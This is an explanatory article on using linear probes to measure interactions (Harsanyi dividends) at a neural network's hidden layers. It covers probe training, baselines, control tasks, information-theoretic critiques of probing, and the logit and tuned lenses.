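# Extracting interactions from a neural network's hidden layers with linear probes, and what probing can and cannot show

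## What a linear probe is and what an interaction is

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the numbers inside a neural network to find out what information about the input those numbers contain. Training the probe does not change the network. Probes belong to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing a network's internal representations.

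An interaction is a number that measures what a group of inputs, such as the words "not" and "good", contributes jointly to a network's output, beyond what its members contribute separately. It is also called a Harsanyi dividend, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used probes to calculate interactions at the hidden layers of image and text classifiers. This let them track which joint effects appear and disappear as an input passes through the network.

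### Layers, features and log-odds

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the input (pixels, or numbers that stand for words), and each later layer computes a new list from the previous one. In a classifier, the last layer produces a probability for each possible label. The layers between the first and last are the hidden layers, and the numbers a layer produces for an input are that layer's features.

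A network that sorts phrases into positive and negative should label "not good" as negative. Suppose that one of its hidden layers has only three features, with values of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 for this phrase. (All numbers for "not good", here and below, are invented.) A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant. With weights of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.6 and a constant of −0.3, the sum is 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 2.2. The sigmoid function converts this sum into a probability, here 0.90 that the phrase is negative. With more than two labels, the classifier computes one sum per label, and a related function, the softmax, converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights and the constant, but not the features, so that the probabilities fit the known labels as closely as possible.

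The log-odds undo the squeezing. If p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label, the log-odds are log(p/(1−p)), with the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives 0, 0.9 gives 2.2 and 0.1 gives −2.2. For a classifier with two labels, the log-odds equal the weighted sum, with the sign flipped if the correct label is "positive".

Log-odds are harder to read than probabilities, but they are better for adding and subtracting the effects of words. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, which leaves little room for a confident classifier to become more confident. A word that moves a classifier from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.09 in probability, while a word that moves it from 0.50 to 0.90 adds 0.40. In log-odds, the two words add similar amounts, 2.4 and 2.2.

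### Where probes come from

Researchers had trained classifiers on word representations since at least 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to every layer of an image classifier and called the classifiers "probes". They started from an apparent contradiction. A result in information theory, the data processing inequality, covers any chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only through Y:

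$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Each layer of an ordinary network depends on the input only through the layer before it, so no layer can hold more information about the picture or its label than the previous layer does. If a photograph shows a lion, the raw pixels are already enough to determine that, and the layers can only keep or lose this information.

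Data can contain information in a form that is hard to use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal printout of an image file. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to get away. Nobody would try to find the lion by adding up weighted pixels, however. Alain and Bengio wanted to measure how usable a layer's features are, and a linear classifier is a natural way to do that because the network's own last layer is one. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because the probes take readings without changing what they measure.

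They took readings in two large networks for classifying photographs, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and had a particular question about each. Each block of ResNet-50 adds a correction to the features that it receives, and researchers disagreed on whether successive blocks merely refine one representation or change it more fundamentally. Inception v3 has a side branch with a classifier of its own, and Alain and Bengio wondered whether that branch runs ahead of the main output early in training. (It did, by a little.)

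More generally, probes on deeper layers usually made fewer errors. A probe on the raw input of ResNet-50 got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%. In Inception v3, the error also fell almost without interruption.

The size of the layers does not account for that fall in error. ResNet-50 has too many features per layer for a convenient probe, so Alain and Bengio pooled each channel (one map of the image) into a single number. The number of channels grows with depth, so the first block's probe received 256 numbers and the last block's received 2,048. More numbers alone might lower the error. But the error still fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, and the only rise came where the number of channels doubled.

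Alain and Bengio found that linear separability rose with depth. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) defines linear separability as the highest accuracy that any linear classifier can reach on a set of features. The rise somewhat surprised Alain and Bengio, because training directly requires only the last layer to make the classes separable, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

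Whether probes improve with depth depends on what they predict. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same labels that the networks had learned to predict. Language models usually learn to predict text instead, and their last layer is often not the best one to probe. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that intermediate layers often gave better features than the final one across 32 text-embedding tasks. The pattern can also differ between labels within one model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on Qwen3-1.7B grew steadily better with depth at telling refusals from wrong answers, while probes for whether an answer was correct peaked in the middle of the network. Cheng and colleagues trained their probes on the network's own task, so a rise with depth is most likely in their setting.

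### The parts of a probing experiment

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, gave each part of such an experiment a symbol. The probed network is $f$. It maps an input $x$ to a predicted label $\hat{y}$, and it learned to do so from an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$ of inputs with their labels. The features of layer $l$ are $f_l(x)$. The probe $g$ maps these features to a prediction $\hat{z}$ of some property $z$, and it learns from a probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$ of inputs whose property is known. A performance measure, usually accuracy, then gives a result for the probe:

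$$\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$$

A probe's accuracy depends on all four items in the brackets, so the same network can give a different result with another kind of probe or another probing dataset. High accuracy shows only that the property can be decoded from the features, not whether the network uses it.

In Belinkov's example, $f$ classifies the sentiment of a text and $g$ predicts parts of speech, so the network and the probe have different tasks. Cheng and colleagues instead train the probe to predict the same label as the network ($z$ is $y$) on the same training data ($\mathcal{D}_P$ is $\mathcal{D}_O$), so they don't have to guess in advance which property to look for.

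### Masking, and the interaction of two words

Interactions need a way to take parts of the input away. The parts are the input variables, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. To mask a variable is to replace it with a baseline value that stands for its absence. For text Cheng and colleagues used a special placeholder token, and for images the average value of that variable over all samples. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) has a compact way to write this. If $S$ is the set of variables to keep, then variable $i$ of the masked input $x_S$ is

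$$(x_S)_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } i \text{ is in } S \\ b_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $b_i$ is the baseline value. Each variable is either kept or masked, so an input with n variables has 2ⁿ versions, counting the untouched one. Two words give four. Suppose that a classifier scores the four versions of "not good" like this:

| Words kept | Probability of "negative" | Log-odds |
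|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| "good" only | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| "not" only | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.0 |

The interaction between the two words is the score with both present, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither:

2.2 − (−2.2) − 0.4 + 0.0 = 4.0

The last term is the score with neither word, and it is there because each effect is measured as a change from that score. The calculation subtracts it once for the pair and adds it back twice for the single words, which leaves it with a plus sign. It happens to be zero here, but in general it is not. On its own, "good" changes the score by −2.2 and "not" changes it by 0.4, so if the words didn't interact, the two together would change it by −1.8. In fact they change it by 2.2, and the difference of 4.0 is the effect of negation, which neither word has alone.

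This is an AND interaction, because the effect appears only when every word in the set is present. An OR interaction appears when at least one word in the set is present. In a review that calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", either word might be enough to reveal the verdict, and the second would add little. The number of variables in an interaction is its order, so "not" with "good" has order two. Larger sets use the same alternating plus and minus signs, over more masked versions. The computation grows quickly with the number of variables, so Cheng and colleagues chose sentences of ten words, which have 1,024 versions each, and picked ten or twelve patches per image.

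### Why a hidden layer needs a probe

The calculation for "not good" adds and subtracts scores, so it needs exactly one number for each version of the input. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) defines interactions on a single number from the network's output, which for a classifier can be the log-odds of the target class. A hidden layer produces many numbers. Each layer had 1,024 neurons in the simplest network that Cheng and colleagues studied, and the first block of ResNet-50 produces 28 × 28 × 256 features, or about 200,000.

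Calculating an interaction for every feature separately would give thousands of values per pair of words, many of which might have nothing to do with sentiment. The values also would not help to compare layers, because features in different layers do not correspond to one another. The seventeenth feature of layer three, for example, has no known counterpart in layer four.

Cheng and colleagues trained a probe on each layer and used its log-odds for the correct label as the layer's score, so that every layer has a score on the same scale and for the same label. Each masked version of the phrase goes through the network as far as layer $l$, the probe turns the resulting features into log-odds, and the four scores for "not good" give an interaction for that layer. If the interaction were near zero at an early layer and 4.0 at a later one, that would suggest that the layers in between had put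 the negation into a form that a linear classifier can use.

A linear probe's score does not reflect information in the features that a linear classifier cannot use. Cheng and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted to measure how useful the features are for classification as they stand, although a more complex probe would probably extract more from each layer. They interpreted their results for early layers as a sign that those layers hold many simple local patterns that the probe cannot yet use.

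To extract interactions from a network's hidden layers, a researcher freezes the trained network and trains a linear probe on each layer's features, with the network's own labels as the target. The researcher then runs the kind of checks Belinkov's review recommends, to see whether the probe's accuracy is meaningful and holds on new data. The next step is to take one input, mask every possible subset of its variables, run each version through the network and record the probe's log-odds. The researcher uses these scores to compute the layer's AND and OR interactions and keeps the salient ones, usually those above 5% of the largest effect. Comparing them with those of the network's final output shows which of the output's interactions the layer already has, which it still lacks, and which of the layer's interactions the later layers drop.

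## Training the probe on a hidden layer

With the network frozen, the probe that Cheng and colleagues train on layer $l$, with features $f^{(l)}(x)$, gives label $y$ the probability

$$p^{(l)}(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(W^{(l)} f^{(l)}(x) + b^{(l)}\right)_y$$

where $W^{(l)}$ holds a row of weights for each label and $b^{(l)}$ a constant for each label.

A researcher who only wants to know a probe's accuracy doesn't need to train it very precisely. Alain and Bengio advised people who find the readings useful not to worry too much about how close a probe is to its optimum. Measuring interactions requires more care, because they are sums and differences of log-odds, and log-odds can double without changing any prediction.

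### Choosing the label

Researchers have to choose in advance which property a probe will predict. Belinkov counts this as a limitation of probing because it restricts them to properties that someone has already annotated, often only in English. It also steers them towards properties they already believe matter for the task, which can bias their conclusions. He knew of one attempt to loosen the restriction, by Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), whose probe learned its own clusters while predicting a broader property. Some clusters matched known categories, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others matched categories not usually annotated in common datasets.

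Cheng and colleagues train the probe to predict the network's own label, so the annotation already exists and they don't have to argue that the label is relevant to the network's task. They also don't need to suspect beforehand that "not" and "good" work together, because the later calculation covers every subset of the chosen words. But the dataset's creators still chose the label in advance, so using it only partly avoids Belinkov's problem.

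The probe is trained to predict the correct label, not the network's prediction. If the network classifies an image of a cat as a dog, the probe's target for that image is still "cat".

A probe trained to predict one label does not detect information in the layer that is unrelated to that label, and there can be a lot of it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple coloured objects and asked them to say in one word whether a certain object was present. A linear probe on the best layer of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, identified the colour of the object in question with 85% accuracy, compared with 12% for guessing. Another probe estimated the number of other objects in the picture, which no question had mentioned, with an average error of 0.6, against a baseline of 2.0. A probe trained only to predict the yes-or-no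 answer would not reveal the colour or the number.

### Choosing the layer

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on a single layer of each language model to detect spam and dishonesty. They noted that the best layer for a concept is not known beforehand. Cheng and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by probing layers throughout each network. For separate tests of how stable interactions are and whether different networks share them, they picked one layer per network, usually two thirds of the way to the output. This was the sixth of nine blocks in ResNet-20, an image classifier, and the eighth of twelve in the language model BERT.

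A layer usually consists of several operations, and a researcher can read the features before or after any of them. Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step in a small network for handwritten digits. In the trained network, the probes' test error fell from each point to the next, with one minor exception just before the activation function of the first fully connected layer. A researcher repeating an experiment should therefore read the features at the same point as the original, although the differences in this network were mostly small.

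### Turning the features into a vector

A linear probe takes a list of numbers, but a convolutional layer produces a stack of two-dimensional channels. The simplest solution is to flatten the stack into one long list. In the standard ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the first stage has 16 channels of 32 × 32 values. That makes 16,384 features, so a ten-class probe needs 163,840 weights. This is more than three weights for each of the 50,000 training images, and about 60% of the number of parameters in the whole ResNet-20, which has about 270,000.

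Alain and Bengio pooled the activations of ResNet-50 before probing them. In the first stage of ResNet-20, pooling would leave the probe only 16 features and 160 weights. Pooling also discards where a pattern appears in the image, whereas a probe on the flattened activations can weight the same pattern differently in different places.

The two methods also diverge with depth:

| Stage of ResNet-20 | Flattened features | Pooled features |
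|---|---|---|
| First | 16,384 | 16 |
| Second | 8,192 | 32 |
| Third | 4,096 | 64 |

Probes on flattened activations get smaller towards the output, while probes on pooled activations get larger, so comparing layers also means comparing probes of different sizes. Cheng and colleagues do not state which method they used. This makes their results for early layers hard to reproduce, because the choice there changes the number of weights a thousandfold.

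For larger networks, flattening quickly becomes impractical. The first few layers of Inception v3 have a few million features each, and Alain and Bengio found that a single probe could take up several gigabytes. For that network, they trained each probe on a fixed random subset of the features. They also considered learning a projection to a smaller space, but the projection matrix can need even more storage than the probe. Another reason for using fewer features was that very large models can fit even random labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a probe with enough features to do that would give meaningless results.

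Transformers, the networks behind current language models, produce a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), but the probe needs one vector for the whole text. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested four solutions: the average over all tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, and a weighted average. BERT's usual classifier uses a special token at the start of the sentence, so that token is a natural choice for a probe too. Cheng and colleagues do not state which token or average they used.

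The choice could affect their results for early layers. The special token enters BERT with the same vector for every sentence, and it picks up information about the words only as the layers mix the tokens. A probe on this token would find little in the first layers even if the word vectors already encoded the sentiment. Cheng and colleagues report that the low layers of BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, usually lacked the interactions found in the final output. If they probed the special token, that may be part of the reason.

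### Loss, optimiser and stopping point

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct label. For a linear probe this loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one. Cheng and colleagues minimised it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD computes the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that loss. The learning rate controls how far the weights move.

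| Probed network | Dataset | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer fully connected network | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.01 | 256 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-20 | MNIST | 0.001 | 256 |
| Seven-layer network and VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 256 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 100 |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.00002 | 32 |
| BERT | SST-2 | 0.00001 | 16 |

Cheng and colleagues say these settings generally match those of the original networks. They do not give the number of passes through the data, a stopping rule, or any penalty on large weights.

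The learning rates for the two language models are at least 50 times smaller than those for the image networks. Researchers often use such small rates to fine-tune a large pretrained network, because big steps could destroy what it has already learned. A new linear probe has no earlier learning to preserve, and if training is brief, small steps may leave it well short of the minimum, which would make its log-odds too small.

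A common way to decide when to stop training is to set aside some examples for validation and stop when the probe no longer improves on them. Alain and Bengio did this with 10,000 images in their experiment on handwritten digits. Tyagi and Heimersheim were studying cases with only a handful of positive examples, so they fixed their settings in advance instead of using a validation set.

A final test needs examples that were not used to train the probe or choose its settings. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked several questions about each picture and made noisy copies of it, so they split their data by picture, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Otherwise, the test set could have included pictures used in training, with only the question or the noise changed. Cheng and colleagues do not report how accurate their probes were on held-out data.

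### Why the size of the log-odds depends on when training stops

If a two-label probe classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights and constants lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Doubling them also doubles the log-odds of every example. For an example whose correct label has log-odds of 2.2, the loss drops from 0.105 to 0.012. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so no finite set of weights minimizes it, and training without a penalty on large weights keeps enlarging them.

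A single misclassified example is enough to limit the growth of the weights. If the log-odds of its correct label are −2.2, doubling the weights raises its loss from 2.3 to 4.4. As the weights keep growing, the increase in its loss eventually exceeds the total decrease on the other examples.

The growth is easy to calculate for a probe with a single feature that equals 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. With no constant, the log-odds of every example equal the probe's one weight, $w$, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes it by

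$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{w}}$$

The steps get smaller as $w$ grows, but they never reach zero. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting weight of 0, the log-odds are about 2.2 after 1,000 steps, 4.6 after 10,000 and 6.9 after 100,000. The probe's accuracy is 100% from the first step, so it does not show when training stopped.

Real probes have many features, and their weights can change direction as well as size. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that on any linearly separable dataset the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin boundary, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result on direction to learning rates so large that the loss does not fall steadily, and includes an experiment on 1,000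 images of the digits 0 and 8. Adam, an alternative to SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, can lead to a different direction.

Perfect separation is most likely in the deepest layers. A network's last layer is itself a linear classifier, so if the network labels every training image correctly, the features just before that layer must be separable. Cheng and colleagues trained their probes on the same images as the networks, so perfect separation is likely at that depth for networks that fit their training data well. An early layer can be separable simply because it has more features than there are training examples. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) considers this case, in which infinitely many directions can label the training data correctly but some of them work badly on new data. The flattened first stage of ResNet-20 has 16,384 features, which is fewer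 than the number of examples if the researcher trains the probe on all 50,000 images, but more if they use only 10,000.

The usual remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Tyagi and Heimersheim used one for their linear probes, with the standard strength (C = 1.0 in their software). In the example with one feature, with the same penalty and 1,000 training examples, the loss would be lowest at log-odds of about 5.2, and further training would not change that value. The size of the log-odds then depends on the strength of the penalty and the number of examples, and a researcher can report both.

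Without a penalty, the stopping point affects the raw interactions. If the weights and constants of a two-label probe double, the interaction between "not" and "good" doubles from 4.0 to 8.0. The method of Cheng and colleagues removes much of this effect. It sets the threshold for a salient interaction at a fixed share of the largest interaction effect, so the threshold doubles as well. Before comparing average strengths across layers, it divides each interaction by the average difference between the layer's score for a complete input and its score for a fully masked one. A pure change of scale cancels out for a two-label probe and roughly cancels out for a confident ten-label probe. A change in the direction of the weights does not cancel out and can produce different interactions.

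### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A course chapter by the Bau Lab presents lenses, another family of methods, as a way to avoid needing predefined labels. A lens converts the features of a hidden layer in a next-token language model into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary still limits what a lens can show.

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training at all. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector, and after the last layer the network normalises this vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to score the tokens. The logit lens applies those last operations early, to the vector $h_l$ at layer $l$:

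$$\tilde{p}_l = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_l)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and LN the normalisation. The result is what the network would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to measure how close each layer is to a state from which the network could read out the answer directly. The prompts are short family stories that end in a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the next word should be "daughter". In one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens found the correct answer to the hardest stories up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers, but only 10% of the time at the final layer, where the top prediction was often a blank line. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because the model had learned to expect a different prompt format.

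The logit lens decodes intermediate layers as if they represented information in the same way as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found that this often doesn't work. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Even where its predictions look sensible, they are hard to interpret, because the representation of a feature can drift from layer to layer.

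Their tuned lens corrects for the drift with a trained linear map and a constant for each layer, which translate the layer's vector into the form that the output matrix expects:

$$\hat{p}_l = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{LN}(A_l h_l + c_l)\right)$$

As with a probe, the network stays frozen, but the training target is the network's own final distribution over tokens, even when the network is wrong. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters, and its predictions were closer to the final output than those of the logit lens. For Phi-4-Reasoning on the hardest family stories, the target would often be the blank line, even at layers where the logit lens gives the right relation.

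| Method | What training adjusts | Training target | What a researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of Cheng and colleagues | Weights and constants for each label | The correct label | How well a linear classifier can get the correct label from this layer |
| Logit lens | Nothing | None | What the network would predict if it stopped here |
| Tuned lens | A linear map and a constant for each layer | The network's final output | How well this layer already predicts what the network will output |

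Fedzechkina and colleagues also measured how much information a tuned lens leaves out. They recorded the lens's readings for the two answer tokens, "yes" and "no", at every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained a linear probe to recover the object's colour from those readings alone. The probe was right 62% of the time, compared with 85% for a probe on the full features of the best layer. With only the final scores for the two tokens, accuracy was 14%, barely above chance.

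Either lens could supply the single score needed to compute an interaction, since a token's probability can be converted to log-odds. The logit lens would not work on most layers of the image networks, because it requires a layer to have the same width as the final layer. ResNet-20's output matrix takes 64 numbers, but its first stage has only 16 channels. A probe can be fitted to a layer of any width, and a researcher could also train it to predict the network's output probabilities instead of the correct labels. Its interactions would then describe how the network arrives at its own answer, even when that answer is wrong.

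## Judging the probe's accuracy with baselines and controls

Belinkov gives the example of a probe that classifies 87.8% of a test set correctly. He asks whether that accuracy is high or low, and what researchers should compare it with.

The simplest baseline is a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the most common label. If 85% of the film reviews in a test set are positive, this majority baseline scores 85%, so a probe that scores in the high 80s is barely better. In CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are the same size, the baseline scores 10%. A probe that clearly beats it has found information in the features that helps predict the label. The raw input also contains that information, so the network may have contributed little.

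### Lower and upper bounds

A stricter baseline is the same kind of probe trained on simpler features, such as raw pixels. A linear classifier gets about 92% of MNIST digits right from raw pixels, so 87.8% at a hidden layer would mean the network had so far made the digits harder to separate. On CIFAR-10, linear classifiers reach only about 40% from raw pixels, so 87.8% would be a large improvement that the layers must have produced.

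For text, the simpler features can be word vectors that ignore context. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector without context and then adds context in two further layers. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 93.7% accuracy from the vectors without context and 97.5% from the next layer. Context added only 3.8 points because English words tend to keep the same part of speech.

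Researchers also train probes on a copy of the network with random weights. A random layer scrambles its input but rarely erases it, and a probe can often undo enough of the scrambling to score well. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, put untrained layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on the untrained layers got 96.3% of the parts of speech right, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the untrained layers scored 79.9% and the trained ones 89.7% and 84.5%. Training the layers added less than a point on the first task and about five to ten points on the second. These gaps measure only the effect of training the layers above the word vectors, because the word vectors themselves were always trained.

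An upper bound, or skyline, shows how much higher the probe's accuracy could be. Belinkov lists three kinds: human performance, the best published result, and a model trained on the probing task without being restricted to frozen features. If the skyline is 88%, a probe at 87.8% has nearly matched the best known performance. If the skyline is 99%, either the layer has lost some of the information or the probe cannot extract it, and the comparison does not show which.

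When the probe and the network share a task, as in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the network can serve as the skyline. It has already been trained freely on the same labels, and its last layer is a linear classifier, like the probe. The gap between the accuracy of a layer's probe and that of the network then shows how much processing the remaining layers must still do before a linear classifier can match the final output.

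### Control tasks and selectivity

Baselines do not show how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. The probe is trained on the correct labels, so if the features identify each word, it can learn that "dog" is a noun even if the network has no representation of nouns. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their material.

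They measured that skill with control tasks, in which the labels are random and a probe has to memorise them. For parts of speech, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the real dataset, here newspaper text in which every word carries one of 45 tags.
2. For each distinct word, draw one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. "Run" might become a preposition everywhere.
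4. Train the same kind of probe on the same features, with the random tags as labels.
5. Test it on new sentences, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

The difference is the probe's selectivity. A perfect memoriser would get every word right that occurred in the training data and would have to guess the rest. These are the results for ELMo's first layer with context:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
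|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through ten numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the random one, so memorising could easily explain its small advantage on the real task. Adding a second hidden layer made little difference. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, and making it compress its input to ten numbers barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Penalising large weights or training on fewer examples could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it mostly didn't raise selectivity on part-of-speech tagging.

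Low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached a good score by memorising, but not that it did. Hewitt and Liang looked for evidence of memorisation in the probes' errors. Their nonlinear probe often labelled singular names ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", while the linear probe made this error much less often. They suspect that the nonlinear probe combined separate cues for "plural" and "name" into a category that the features did not already contain.

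Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer are 0.6 points more accurate than those on its second, but probes on the second are 5.4 points more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being easier to read from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe there to memorise. Anyone who compares probes across depth, as Cheng and colleagues do, may therefore be partly measuring how easily a probe can memorise from each layer.

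Control-task accuracy depends on the features as well as the probe, which is a weakness in the design because only the probe is supposed to be able to learn the task. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in the same results shows that the linear probe got 75.7% of the random tags right on the untrained layers, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. The features evidently help, because they encode the identity of the word, which determines the random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached the same objection using a different method, which prompts the language model itself for the label instead of training a separate classifier. That method still scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task.

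Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Because words recur, a probe can memorise a random tag for "run" in one sentence and reproduce it in another. Whole sentences rarely recur, so if every review gets a random label, the labels of the test reviews have no connection to anything in the training data, and every probe scores at chance. Selectivity is then just accuracy on the real task minus chance. Photographs have the same problem, so the design does not carry over to any of the tasks that Cheng and colleagues studied.

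A researcher could instead train the probe on random labels and measure its accuracy on the *training* examples. This shows how much the probe can memorise, but no longer tests what it memorised on new data. For a linear probe, the result depends heavily on the number of features. A probe on the 16,384 features of ResNet-20's flattened first stage could probably fit any labels on 10,000 images. One trained on BERT's 768 features for the roughly 67,000 training phrases of SST-2 would do little better than chance.

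### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be simple. They take probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between the features $h$ and the property $z$. Let $H(z)$ be the uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the features, in bits, and $H(z \mid h)$ the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but the probe's average loss on new data, $H_q(z \mid h)$, can never be smaller than it. Therefore

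$$I(z;h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h) \ge H(z) - H_q(z \mid h)$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information the features carry about the property, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, the features encoding the property and the probe learning the task are not competing explanations, because a probe can learn the task only from features that carry the information.

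Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to one is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, and the most common tag for any other word. Choosing probes for their selectivity thus means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although people learn much of a language, such as its vocabulary, by memorising it. On the plural names, they reply that the nonlinear probe is more accurate overall, so it misreads the features less often than the linear one.

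In place of a control task they propose a control function, which changes the features and leaves the labels alone. Their main example replaces BERT's vector for a word with a fastText vector, which is the same for that word in every sentence. The gain is how much more information the original features hold:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(z;h) - I(z;c(h))$$

where $c$ is the control function. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's features reduced it to 0.23 bits and a probe on fastText to 0.39, for a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT came out ahead in only five of eleven languages. On the grammatical links between words, where context matters more, it came out ahead in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

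In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because processing never adds information. So the probes on BERT's features must have fallen further short of the best possible probe than the probes on fastText did, even though Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 nonlinear probes for each estimate and kept the best.

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) concluded from theory and experiments that randomising the labels and randomising the features are equivalent controls. Belinkov describes the two criteria as almost equivalent. Researchers should therefore select much the same probe with either control, and Zhu and Rudzicz recommend using one rather than relying on the probe's loss alone. Their result requires the control to be random, so it doesn't obviously cover Pimentel and colleagues'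 main comparison, which uses non-random fastText vectors.

A theorem in Pimentel and colleagues' own paper raises a bigger difficulty for the most powerful probe. They assume that BERT never gives two different sentences exactly the same features, which is plausible because the features are long lists of real numbers. In principle, someone could then recover the sentence from its features, so the features hold exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about English rather than about BERT, and it would do just as well on an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct.

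Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion. They recommend that future work focus on how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave measuring this to others. The two sides disagree about which probe to use, but they agree that the mere presence of information is not the interesting thing to measure.

The choice of probe has sometimes mattered less in practice than the dispute suggests. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but ranked the representations in the same order. He also describes a compromise from another 2020 paper by Pimentel and colleagues, which calls for reporting accuracy for probes ranging from simple to complex.

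### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov measure ease of extraction by treating probing as a problem of sending messages. A sender has the features and the labels, a receiver has only the features, and the sender must send the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. A good probe makes the message short, but the receiver doesn't have the probe, and sending its weights would also take bits. The minimum description length is the length of the shortest message that covers both the labels and the probe.

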